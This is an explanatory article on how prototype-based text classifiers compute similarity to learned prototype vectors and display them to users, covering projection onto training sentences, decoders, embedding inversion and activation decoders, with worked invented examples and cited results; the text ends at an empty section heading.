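# How prototypes are represented and shown to users in text models

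## How a text classifier uses prototypes

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews or toxic and harmless online comments. A prototype-based classifier does this by comparing each new text with a set of learned reference points, called prototypes. Each prototype counts towards a category, and it counts more the closer the text is to it.

Prototype classifiers are attractive because their comparisons can double as an explanation. Researchers usually explain an ordinary neural network by fitting a simpler account to its behaviour afterwards, and that account may be wrong. A prototype classifier can show the comparisons that actually produced its answer. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) likens this to a physician who diagnoses a patient by remembering earlier patients. But the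 classifier compares lists of numbers, and a user can't learn from those why it marked a review as negative. Designers therefore choose words to show in place of the numbers, and the explanation is only as good as the match between the two.

The idea came from image classifiers. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), Li, Liu and colleagues classified handwritten digits by their distance from 15 learned prototypes. A decoder (a network that turns vectors back into images) could draw each prototype. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues identified bird species and showed each prototype as a patch of a training photograph, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow.

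Li and colleagues point out that "prototype" has several meanings. In research on learning from very few examples, a prototype is often the average of the examples for one class. In the text models described here, it is a vector (a list of numbers) that the model learns during training, and a class can have dozens of prototypes.

### From a text to an embedding

ProSeNet, a model by Ming and colleagues, is a convenient example because they tested it on Yelp restaurant reviews. They kept only reviews of fewer than 25 words, which left about 106,000. The first step is to split a review into tokens, the units that the model reads. ProSeNet's tokens were whole words, but many other models split rare words into pieces.

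The encoder is the network that turns the tokens into a vector. ProSeNet's encoder is an LSTM, an older type of network that processes the words in order and updates a list of numbers after each one. The final list is the embedding of the review. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) instead uses transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but the remaining steps are nearly the same.

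The numbers in a review's embedding can be treated as coordinates, which make the review a point in a space with many dimensions. The review's position in that space is meaningful, although no single number has a meaning that anyone could look up. Training arranges the space so that reviews with the same label tend to end up near each other.

### The prototype layer and the similarity score

Prototype vectors are points in that same space. The prototype layer stores them (ProSeNet started with 100 for the choice between positive and negative) and measures the distance *d* from the review's embedding to each one. This is ordinary straight-line distance: subtract one list from the other, number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The layer then converts each distance into a similarity score:

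similarity = exp(−d²)

Here exp is the exponential function, so a distance of 0 gives a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A distance of 0.5 gives 0.78, 1 gives 0.37, and 2 gives 0.02. A prototype only moderately far from a review therefore has almost no effect on its classification.

Training also sets the positions of the prototypes. Besides penalising wrong predictions, the method of Ming and colleagues pulls each training text towards its closest prototype and each prototype towards its closest training text, and pushes apart prototypes that get too close to each other. Without the push, many prototypes were near-duplicates.

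Other models measure similarity in other ways, so a score means little outside the model that produced it. Friedrich and colleagues mostly used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not their lengths. Chen and colleagues used a logarithmic score that can go well above 1. In their example, the head of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against the matching prototype.

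A high score means that two points are close in the model's space, but a person would not necessarily find the two texts alike. Ming and colleagues tested this by asking crowd workers to read a review and pick which of three prototype texts expressed the most similar sentiment. One was the model's top match and the other two were random. The model's match agreed with the workers' majority choice 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for an individual worker. These rates are fairly close, but the random alternatives made the test easy, and the figures exclude questions where most workers answered "none of the above".

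### Class weights and the prediction

The model learns a class weight for each pairing of a prototype with a class. It multiplies the prototype's similarity score by this weight, which determines whether the similarity counts for or against the class. The model then adds up the products for each class and uses softmax to turn the totals into probabilities that sum to one.

Ming and colleagues print a worked example for the input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", which ProSeNet classifies as Negative:

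| Text printed for the prototype | Similarity score | Class weight for Negative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| good food but worst service | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Total | | | 1.78 |

The total of about 1.78 covers only the most similar prototypes. For brevity, the example leaves out the others, which add small amounts. It also gives no total for Positive, so the probability of Negative can't be calculated from it. Softmax would give Negative 86% if the Positive total were 0 and 69% if it were 1.

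The prototype "service is really slow" gets less than half the score of "good food but worst service", even though it shares more words with the complaint in the input. This is probably because the embedding covers the whole sentence. Both the input and the higher-scoring prototype praise the food and then complain, and Ming and colleagues did find prototypes that capture this kind of turn on the word "but". Still, this explanation is a reader's guess from comparing the two texts, because the model outputs the score of 0.69 without a reason.

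A prototype's class weight can matter more than its similarity to the input, so similarity scores alone can mislead users about which prototypes matter most. Friedrich and colleagues show the explanation for the review "I really like the good food and kind service here." The most similar prototype listed also praises food and service. Its similarity of 0.90 is multiplied by a weight of only 1.21, so it adds about 1.1. The prototype at the top of the list describes a "great hidden gem" and good times with friends, but doesn't mention food or service. Its similarity is only 0.52, but its weight is 8.07, so it adds 4.20.

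ProSeNet allows no negative weights, so a prototype can only add to a class's score. This design choice keeps the explanation simple. Chen and colleagues instead start training with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class, so that resembling one bird species counts against the others. With two classes, one signed weight per prototype can be enough. For example, *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024) lists, for a text of the negative class, a prototype with a similarity of 0.657 and a "sentiment weight" of −0.956. Hase and Bansal (2020) dropped the weighted sum in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They kept exp(−d²), gave each class in their movie-review model 40 prototypes, and let the single closest prototype decide. This shortens the explanation, because one prototype accounts for the winning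 score.

Using prototypes to classify text need not reduce accuracy much. On the two-class Yelp task, ProSeNet was 95.5% accurate and a plain LSTM 95.6%, and using more than about 40 prototypes helped little. Friedrich and colleagues had more mixed results with transformers. On movie reviews, adding prototypes lowered one encoder's accuracy by 12 percentage points and raised another's by 14.

### The vector and the text printed beside it

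The prototype vector, which the model computes with, is easy to confuse with the displayed text, the words that represent the vector on the screen. In the pizza example, 0.69 and 2.1 come from the vector and its class weight. The phrase "good food but worst service" is not used in the calculation, so if someone changed only that phrase, the prediction would still be Negative and the total still 1.78.

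Ming and colleagues accept that prototype vectors are "not readily interpretable", so ProSeNet uses projection, which replaces each vector with the embedding of a training text that can be shown to users. Not every model does this, and when a vector is not close to the embedding of its displayed text, the text may describe it only roughly.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based image models, gives three reasons such models are usually called interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can confirm the first two by reading the model's design. The third is much harder to settle because people judge it by looking at how the prototype is displayed.

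### Embeddings that carry their surroundings

Some models compare prototypes with the embeddings of single words or short phrases instead of whole texts. Older, static embeddings gave each word one fixed vector, but modern encoders produce contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector also carries information from the words around it. The "slow" in "slow but worth the wait" therefore has a different vector from the "slow" in "slow and rude". A prototype could lie close to one and far from the other, but a display that printed only the word would look the same for both.

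Context has a large effect on a word's vector. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors that three language models gave to the same word in different sentences. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation among them. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much each input word influences each vector inside BERT, a widely used transformer encoder. A word's own share in its vector was typically 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last, with the rest coming from its neighbours. The word still usually remained the largest single contributor, and a simple learned transformation could recover it from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. So printing the word beside its vector isn't wrong, but it leaves out most of what influenced the vector.

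Newer models show a similar pattern. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's vectors, using models from the Llama, Phi and OPT families. Reconstruction worked best from determiners (words like "the") and punctuation marks, and worst from nouns. The network also relies on patterns it has learned from ordinary prose, so the results are better evidence of which tokens carry more context than of how much each one carries. They still make it awkward to display prototypes as words, because the vector with the most context may belong to a comma.

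When Friedrich and colleagues used an attention mechanism to choose the words to compare with prototypes, it tended to choose punctuation and very common words. They also tried short windows of adjacent words, which are easier to read, but noted that the wider context in their embeddings "cannot be visualized easily".

### An invented prototype for slow service

To compare the different kinds of display, suppose that a classifier of restaurant reviews has a prototype close to complaints about slow service. The numbers that follow are invented, and each vector has three numbers, while real ones have a hundred or more.

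The prototype vector is (0.9, −0.4, 0.2). A customer writes "We waited an hour for two coffees", which the encoder turns into the embedding (0.5, −0.2, 0.6). The differences between the two vectors are 0.4, −0.2 and −0.4, and their squares add up to the squared distance, d² = 0.36. The similarity score is exp(−0.36), or about 0.70. With an invented class weight of 2.0 for Negative, the prototype adds about 1.40 to the Negative total.

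Nothing in (0.9, −0.4, 0.2) mentions waiters or waiting. Even the name "slow-service prototype" is a piece of displayed text that a person chose. The designers could show the prototype to users in any of these forms:

- A complete training sentence, such as "We waited forty minutes for our drinks and nobody apologised."
- A list of the training reviews closest to the vector, which leaves the user to work out what they have in common.
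- A match for one sentence of a longer review. *ProtoryNet* (2020) compares every sentence with the prototypes and finds the most similar one for each.
- A phrase, such as "waited forty minutes", in place of the whole sentence.
- The whole sentence with the important words highlighted, or with the unimportant ones hidden. Hase and Bansal, for instance, gave users importance scores for up to six words along with the closest prototype.
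- A list of favoured words, such as "slow", "waiting" and "forever", with a written label like "slow service". This form suits a language model, which predicts the next word instead of a class. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), each active prototype adds to the scores of possible next words.

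## Why a prototype vector has no text of its own

A trained prototype is a list of numbers, and most lists of numbers are not the embedding of any text. Image classifiers have the same problem, but a decoder largely solves it because it can turn nearly any vector into a picture of some kind. Vectors can be turned into sentences less reliably.

### How an image model draws its prototypes

Li and colleagues trained their digit classifier together with a decoder. The encoder compressed each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers, and the decoder rebuilt the image from them. Training penalized errors in the rebuilt image as well as misclassified digits. Each prototype vector also had 40 numbers, so the researchers could run it through the same decoder and look at the resulting image. Most of the 15 prototypes came out as convincing handwriting. The model classified 99.22% of new digits correctly,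 compared with 99.23% for a similar network without a decoder or prototypes.

Decoding a prototype into a picture works because each pixel's brightness can take any value between 0 and 1. Halfway between 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.4, which is another shade of grey, so averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a blurred but still viewable picture. The decoder is also continuous, meaning that a small change in the vector makes only a small change in the picture. A prototype that lies between several training images therefore decodes to something that resembles them all.

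The decoded pictures show this blending. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recognise which of 11 angles a computer-drawn car was facing. Colour is irrelevant to that task, and all 11 decoded prototypes had the same "average" colour. One of the digit prototypes looks like a 2 but also has strong class weights for 7 and 8. A viewer can see why, because hiding the tail would make it a 7 and joining the two ends would make it an 8.

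A viewer can also see when a prototype is unrealistic. Training included a penalty that kept each prototype close to at least one training image, and when the researchers removed the penalty from the car model, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real cars.

### Why sentences have no halfway point

Computers store words as numbers too, but those numbers are only positions in a vocabulary list. If "cold" is word 2,000 and "slow" is word 8,000, word 5,000 could be "lemon". There is also no sentence halfway between "The soup was cold" and "The waiter was slow". "The soup was cold and the waiter was slow" makes both complaints in full, and its embedding need not lie midway between the embeddings of the other two.

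Each text has one embedding, so texts cover only separate points in the embedding space. The number of possible texts is enormous, but most are gibberish, and there are gaps between the points however many texts there are.

Training moves prototype vectors freely through these gaps. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model, adjusts each number in a vector by a small amount in the direction that reduces the total error. It doesn't require the vector to land on a text. The penalty on the distance between each training text and its closest prototype can even hold a prototype away from every text, because this penalty is lowest when the prototype sits at the average of the texts around it. Suppose that three reviews surround the invented slow-service prototype, (0.9, −0.4, 0.2). All the numbers here are invented too:

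| Review | Embedding | Squared distance from the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| We waited forty minutes for our drinks and nobody apologised. | (0.9, −0.3, 0.2) | 0.01 |
| Our starters took an hour. | (1.0, −0.3, 0.1) | 0.03 |
| Slow, slow, slow. | (0.8, −0.6, 0.3) | 0.06 |

The prototype is exactly the average of the three embeddings, and no customer wrote a review with that embedding. ProSeNet also pulls each prototype towards the embedding of its closest text, but training balances this against other objectives, so the prototype and that embedding rarely coincide.

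It is also hard to train a decoder to write text for a prototype, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. A text decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. If "late" has a probability of 0.40, raising "slow" from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the output, so there is no gradient to show whether the adjustment helped. This doesn't matter when the decoder is trained on an existing text, because the correct next word is known and training can make it more likely. A prototype has no correct text, so the only way to judge a decoder's sentence is to choose the words, embed the finished sentence and compare the result with the prototype.

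Even a vector that matches a text may match several. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which two texts had similar embeddings without sharing a word. A classifier's encoder is especially likely to merge texts in this way, because its training mainly rewards getting the label right. Just as the car model ignored colour, a restaurant model might ignore whether the customer was waiting for coffee or soup. A picture can show a car in an average colour, but a sentence has to name coffee, name soup or leave out the order, and a decoder that names one adds a detail that the vector doesn't specify.

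For prototypes that represent single words, a decoder could find the right word and still not reproduce the vector, because contextual embeddings depend on the surrounding words.

### Why ProSeNet and Proto-Trex did without a decoder

Ming and colleagues based ProSeNet on the design of Li and colleagues but left out the decoder because it "may not necessarily decode prototypes to meaningful sequences". It would also have made training more demanding, because the model would have had to learn to rebuild whole texts as well as classify them.

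Text is categorical, since a word is either "slow" or "late" and never something in between. The embedding space is continuous, so a prototype can end up at a point that corresponds to no text. Friedrich and colleagues argue that the prototypes in their transformer model, Proto-Trex, can't simply be decoded because the embedding space and the text are both "categorical and not continuous". That description is wrong about the embedding space.

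The objection about computation has weakened since then, because designers can now finish the classifier, freeze its encoder and train a separate decoder on pairs of texts and embeddings. Morris and colleagues did this for existing encoders, and their slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors. It is harder to establish whether the decoder's output means anything, although their results seem at first to show that it does.

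### Recovering a text from its embedding

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text from its embedding alone. Researchers study it mainly as a privacy risk, because companies often store embeddings in databases, assuming that nobody can recover the text from them.

The method of Morris and colleagues, called vec2text, repeatedly guesses and corrects:

1. A language model reads the target embedding and writes a first guess at the text.
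2. The original encoder embeds the guess.
3. A corrector model reads the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and then writes a better guess.
4. The last two steps repeat, often dozens of times.

In one example, the text was a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had the wrong birth date and birthplace, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The fourth guess matched the text exactly. Without correction, vec2text never recovered a text exactly, but with 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidates in each round, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts.

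In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained vec2text for newer commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters.

| Study | Encoder | Texts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
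| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health instructions | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General instructions | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | General instructions | 11.1% |

The lower figures from 2026 don't mean that newer embeddings are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds of correction, didn't search over candidates, and tested on kinds of text they hadn't trained on. Their inexact reconstructions were also close to the originals. On a 100-point measure of similarity in meaning, every encoder averaged more than 87 on every kind of ordinary prose.

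Other inversion methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which needs only a small number of leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text, which needs no training, only the ability to query the encoder. The designers of a prototype classifier are better placed than any of these attackers because they own the encoder and the training texts. Inversion can also work on the vectors of individual words. *ctELM* (2026), a paper on clinical trial embeddings, notes that researchers have recovered text from BERT's contextual embeddings.

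So Ming and colleagues were probably too pessimistic about decoding the embedding of a real, short text. But the encoders in these tests were trained for general use, and an encoder trained only to separate good reviews from bad ones may keep much less of the wording.

### Vectors that no text produced

Inversion tries to recover the text that produced an embedding. A prototype that has drifted into a gap between the embeddings of real texts has no such text, so a decoder's success on real embeddings is weak evidence of what it would output for that prototype.

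The closest evidence comes from Morris and colleagues, who added random noise to embeddings to test whether it would prevent the original text from being reconstructed. At a noise level of 0.01, searching a database with the noisy embeddings worked only about 2% worse, but the BLEU score of the reconstructions, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, fell to 13% of its earlier value. By a rough calculation, this much noise moves a vector of length 1 by about 0.28 in the 768-dimensional space they used. The noisy vector was still near the right texts, but the decoder could no longer accurately reconstruct the original text from it.

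A prototype that lies near some training texts without coinciding with any of them is roughly like a text embedding with noise added. The nearest text would still be easy to find, but a decoder might fail. The comparison isn't exact, because noise moves a vector in a random direction, whereas training moves a prototype in directions that matter for the classification. Morris and colleagues also note that a decoder trained on noisy embeddings might work better.

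*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) defines embedding inversion as finding the text whose embedding is most similar to a target. A language model proposes sentences, and the method passes the best-scoring ones to a correction model. Some sentence will always score best, so the method can still return one even if all of them score badly.

Describing a vector may be easier than finding a text for it. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023) trained a language model to describe embeddings of films, including points between two films where no film exists. Its descriptions of these invented films were more consistent with the vectors than those of language models that worked from text alone. "A courtroom drama with songs" is a reasonable description even if nobody has made the film. Similarly, a decoder might correctly describe the slow-service prototype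 as "complaints about waiting" but fail to produce a review that matches it.

Researchers have long wanted to decode such vectors. *Vec2Sent* (2020) proposed decoding sums and differences of sentence embeddings. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, the vectors that another language model computes internally. These models also accept the difference between two activations, which no single text produced. It is therefore possible to get a readable answer about a vector that has no text, but activation decoders also show how unreliable such an answer can be.

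### What a fluent decoder would hide

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents decoders built at Anthropic that describe an activation without being told what to look for. One model, the verbaliser, reads an activation and writes a short description. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

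Gradients cannot pass through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the researchers used reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. With this training alone, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries that Claude had written of the source texts. The final reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation among activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average.

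The descriptions are informative but often wrong about details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four decoders that Anthropic had released. Another language model, given only a description, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. But when a language model checked each claim in the descriptions against the source text, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of them. Some of those claims could be true of the activation, since the check only compared them with the text, but many were plainly invented. For a source text that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three names, all wrong.

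Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. When Lek and colleagues trained their own decoders on three smaller models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the reconstructions improved. They limited the increase by changing the training signal so that descriptions had to account for a range of possible activations, and the descriptions still became more useful.

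Researchers could catch these errors because they had the text that produced each activation, but a prototype in a gap has no source text. A decoder might turn the slow-service prototype into "The waiter forgot our coffees for an hour and blamed the kitchen", and the user couldn't tell whether the vector encoded the coffee, the hour or the kitchen.

The sentence would be just as readable if the prototype were far from every review. Such a prototype hardly affects any prediction, which the designers would want to know. An image decoder would probably turn it into a strange picture, but a language model has learned to write ordinary prose, so it could turn it into an ordinary restaurant review.

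Designers can check how well the decoded sentence fits by putting it through the classifier's own encoder and calculating its similarity score with the prototype. Suppose the sentence about the coffees has the embedding (0.5, 0.3, 0.6). Its squared distance from the prototype is 0.81, so its score is about 0.44, which is a poor match even though the sentence reads well. The review about waiting forty minutes for drinks scores 0.99.

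This check should use the original encoder. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers first trained a verbaliser on statements that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of the verbaliser's claims were implausible, but the reconstructions still captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% when the initial training used normal summaries. One possible reason is that the descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps reconstruction a lot. Another is that the false claims varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn to use. A classifier's encoder can't adapt to a decoder's output in this way if the designers froze it beforehand.

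Even a sentence with a high similarity score could have wrong details. In the glass-artist example from vec2text, the second guess had a similarity of 0.99 with the right embedding but gave the wrong day of birth and town. To find out which details to trust, the designers could generate many sentences and keep only the details they share. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes earlier work that reduced false answers from activation decoders in this way. If ten decoded sentences all mention waiting but mention different drinks, waiting is probably what they have in common with the prototype.

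No prototype classifier for text appears to have used a trained decoder to show its prototypes. Prototype language models have less need for a decoder because they already convert vectors into scores for possible next words. Classifiers usually use projection instead, which gives each prototype a real sentence that can be shown to users.

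## Replacing the vector with a training sentence

A trained prototype seldom matches the embedding of any text exactly, and a decoder may write a fluent sentence that doesn't fit the prototype. Projection instead replaces the prototype with the embedding of a training text, and the classifier uses that embedding from then on.

### How projection works

Ming and colleagues define the step in one line. Each prototype vector *p* becomes the embedding *e*, out of the embeddings of all the training texts, for which the distance between *e* and *p* is smallest. In practice there are four steps:

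1. Run every training text through the encoder as it currently stands.
2. Measure the distance from each prototype to each of the resulting embeddings.
3. Overwrite each prototype with its nearest embedding, and record which text that embedding came from.
4. Carry on training.

Users see the recorded text. The search is simple but slow. ProSeNet was trained on 60% of about 106,000 Yelp reviews and started with 100 prototypes, so each projection required encoding about 64,000 reviews and computing about 6.4 million distances. The reviews must be encoded again for each projection because the encoder has changed since the previous one.

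Models differ in which training examples can replace a prototype. ProSeNet searches the whole training set. The bird classifier of Chen and colleagues searches only images of the prototype's own class. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) adapts that classifier to text and keeps the restriction. Searching within the class prevents a prototype for negative reviews from being replaced with a positive review, but it can also force the prototype to move further.

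In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) label each prototype with its nearest training sentence but leave the prototype's vector unchanged, so the sentence only approximates the prototype.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that the slow-service prototype has only two numbers, (2.0, 1.0), so that it could be drawn on paper. All the numbers in this example are invented. A customer's review, "We waited an hour for two coffees", has the embedding (2.9, 0.4), and three training reviews lie nearby:

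| Training review | Embedding | Squared distance from the prototype | Squared distance from the customer's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: We waited forty minutes for our drinks and nobody apologised. | (2.0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 2.02 |
| B: Slow, slow, slow. | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.00 | 2.89 |
| C: Our starters took an hour. | (2.9, 1.0) | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Before projection, the squared distance between the customer's review and the prototype is 0.9² + 0.6² = 1.17, so the similarity score is exp(−1.17), or 0.31. Review A is nearest to the prototype, so projection moves the prototype to Review A's position, (2.0, 1.5). The squared distance grows to 0.9² + 1.1² = 2.02, and the score falls to exp(−2.02), or 0.13. With a class weight of 2.0 for Negative, the prototype adds 0.62 to the Negative total before projection and 0.27 after.

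Review C would have suited this customer much better, with a score of 0.70. But projection picks the text nearest to the prototype, regardless of the reviews that customers will write later. The move raises the scores of some of those reviews. For example, the score of a review at (2.0, 1.9) would rise from 0.44 to 0.85.

The damage is limited because the prototype moved a distance of 0.5 (the square root of 0.25), and no review's distance from it can change by more than that. The customer's review went from 1.08 away to 1.42 away. This limit is a good reason for the training penalty that pulls each prototype towards its closest text, since a prototype already near a text moves only a short distance when that text replaces it.

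### When to project

ProSeNet projects its prototypes every four epochs (passes through the training data). Between projections, gradient descent moves the prototype vectors away from the embeddings of their texts. It also changes the encoder, which shifts those embeddings. A prototype's vector therefore matches its displayed text exactly only right after a projection. Ming and colleagues don't state whether training ends with one. The three training runs whose length they report lasted 24, 36 and 40 epochs, all multiples of four, so a projection may well have come last.

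Friedrich and colleagues project their whole-sentence prototypes late in training, then train only the output layer so that its class weights can adapt to the prototypes' new positions. Fanconi and colleagues mix the two schedules. They train for 100 epochs, project every fifth epoch from the halfway point, and train only the output layer in the last three epochs. They also freeze the encoder from the start, so each text's embedding stays the same and a prototype still matches its text after the final projection.

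Refitting the output layer only partly undoes the effects of projection. In the invented example, raising the class weight from 2.0 to about 4.7 would bring the customer's review back to its earlier 0.62. But the same weight applies to every review. A review with the same embedding as review A contributed 1.56 before projection (a score of 0.78 times 2.0) and would now contribute 4.7. Refitting can make a prototype count for more or less, but it can't move the prototype back towards the reviews that projection moved it away from.

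In principle, ProSeNet's schedule could repair more of the damage from replacing the vector, because its encoder is still training and can move the surrounding reviews towards the prototype's new position. Neither group tried both schedules on the same model, so this advantage is unproven.

### What projection guarantees

Once the prototypes and the encoder have stopped changing, a projected prototype is the embedding of its displayed text, so encoding that text again gives the same vector. The score of 0.69 that ProSeNet gives "good food but worst service" is the similarity between the embeddings of two texts that the user can read.

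A user could test this by submitting the displayed text as if it were a new review. If the prototype has been projected, the similarity score must be exactly 1. In the two-dimensional example, review A would have scored only 0.78 before projection, even though it was the nearest text available. ProSeNet's shortened prototypes also score 1, because the model encodes the shortened wording. Friedrich and colleagues, however, gave up on projection for their word-level prototypes because single-word embeddings depend so heavily on context.

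There is also some evidence that the displayed prototypes are responsible for the decisions. When Friedrich and colleagues deleted the most important prototype for each test review, the accuracy of one movie-review model fell from 80.05% to 69.66%. Fanconi and colleagues tested a movie-review model with 20 prototypes, and its accuracy was 82.46% with all of them, 80.16% without the top one, 62.15% without the top two and 27.89% without the top three. The last figure is worse than guessing, probably because the deleted prototypes mostly supported the predicted class, so the other class won without them. The top prototypes therefore decide the outcome, but in this model a user who saw only the first would miss most of the explanation.

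### What it costs in accuracy

Friedrich and colleagues measured the cost of projection with two encoders. SBERT is a version of BERT that its developers trained to produce embeddings of whole sentences. The other encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on each class, over five training runs:

| Encoder and task | No prototypes | Prototypes without projection | Prototypes with projection |
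|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, Yelp reviews | 94.92% | 94.13% | 93.59% |
| SBERT, movie reviews | 84.56% | 83.23% | 80.05% |
| SBERT, toxic comments | 84.40% | 83.11% | 73.19% |
| CLIP, Yelp reviews | 93.78% | 93.41% | 87.16% |
| CLIP, movie reviews | 75.49% | 73.62% | 63.52% |
| CLIP, toxic comments | 80.82% | 80.74% | 67.75% |

The SBERT figures with projection come from the paper's main results. The CLIP figures in those results are identical to the ones in the paper's separate comparison of projection.

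Adding prototypes lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in every row. Projecting them onto training sentences lowered it by a further 0.5 to 13 points. Most of the 12-point loss that prototypes caused for CLIP on movie reviews therefore came from projection, the step that provides sentences to display. Projection also made the results less predictable. CLIP's accuracy on toxic comments varied between runs by about 0.01 points without projection and about 2 points with it.

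ProSeNet also projects its prototypes, yet its accuracy on Yelp was within 0.1 points of a plain LSTM's. One likely reason is that it started with 100 prototypes. Friedrich and colleagues used ten in each model, so each had to cover a large share of the texts, and projecting one badly did a lot of harm. ProSeNet's encoder also kept learning between projections. The tasks may matter too, since Yelp was the easiest of the three for SBERT and projection lowered accuracy by only half a point there.

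Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the purpose. Losing half a point on restaurant reviews is reasonable if the display then matches the vector. A ten-point loss on toxic comments is harder to justify, and a designer might prefer to use more prototypes, or to keep the unprojected vector and show an approximate text.

### What a whole sentence leaves out

A user who sees a projected prototype knows which text the model compared with the input, but not which part of the text mattered. One of the Yelp prototypes that Friedrich and colleagues print complains about delivery, staff, portion size, food quality and price. If it were the closest match to a review that only says the meal was too expensive, the model might have matched them on price, or simply because both customers were angry. Other prototypes in the same model name employees, such as a helpful Jayden and a horrible Jose. Most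 readers will guess that the names are irrelevant, but the display doesn't confirm this.

The same sentence can also be shown for different reasons. Fanconi and colleagues show a prototype that calls a film plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted. It was the most important prototype for two reviews, one saying that a film about existential suffering would only send viewers to sleep and the other blaming a clumsy last scene. "Plodding" fits the first complaint and "poorly written" the second, but users see no difference if only the sentence is displayed.

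The sentence also doesn't show what else the prototype represented before projection. In the two-dimensional example, the prototype lay among three reviews about drinks, starters and slowness in general. After projection the user sees only review A. The other two reviews don't mention drinks or a missing apology, but a reader who sees only A could easily decide that the prototype is about rude staff, even though the model still uses it for slow starters.

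Training makes this worse in a way, because it keeps pulling nearby texts towards the projected vector. The prototype then represents a group, but the user sees only one member. Ming and colleagues found one ProSeNet prototype that represented a style more than a subject, with several short compliments in a row, ending with exclamation marks. They could see this because they also looked at the neighbouring reviews. A reader shown only one review would have no reason to pick out the exclamation marks rather than the things being praised.

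### A test with crowd workers

Ming and colleagues asked crowd workers which of three prototype texts best matched a review. The model's choice agreed with the majority in 61.8% of cases, and an individual worker's choice did in 66.7%. A random choice would agree with the majority about 33% of the time. The test had 70 questions, with an average of about 12.5 usable answers each, and covered a Yelp model that had 80 prototypes with a substantial class weight.

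Each worker's own vote counts towards the majority, which slightly inflates the human figure. The model's figure is inflated more, because both percentages leave out the questions where "none of the above" won. The paper gives a rate of 13.1% for that option. If this is the share of questions it won, the model's choice won in about 54% of all 70 questions.

The researchers then used the answers to repair the model. For each question that the model had got wrong, they looked at the prototype it had chosen and at the reviews closest to that prototype. There were two kinds of repair:

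- They removed five prototypes. The reviews around these had no consistent sentiment, so no sentence could have represented them well.
- They updated 13 prototypes. The reviews around these did agree, but the displayed text was a poor example of them, for instance because part of it was misleading. The researchers replaced it with a better review from the same neighbourhood.

They describe these judgements as subjective, but most of the faults they found were in the choice of sentence rather than in the group of reviews behind it. This is a weakness of projection itself, which picks the nearest text whether or not that text is typical in ways a person would notice.

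After a repair, the chosen text stays fixed and the model recalculates the prototype vector from it whenever the encoder changes, which is the reverse of projection. ProSeNet's accuracy on new reviews rose by only 0.1%. In a second round with crowd workers, the model's choice matched the majority in 68.2% of cases, compared with 69.8% for individual workers.

Ming and colleagues call the model's improvement significant, but they report no statistical test. The gain of 6.4 points is roughly four of the 60 or so questions counted, which could easily be chance. The workers' own agreement also rose by about three points, so the second set of questions may have been a little easier. The study's evidence that people can replace a bad sentence without harming accuracy is stronger than its evidence that doing so makes the explanations clearer.

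### What the encoder counts as alike

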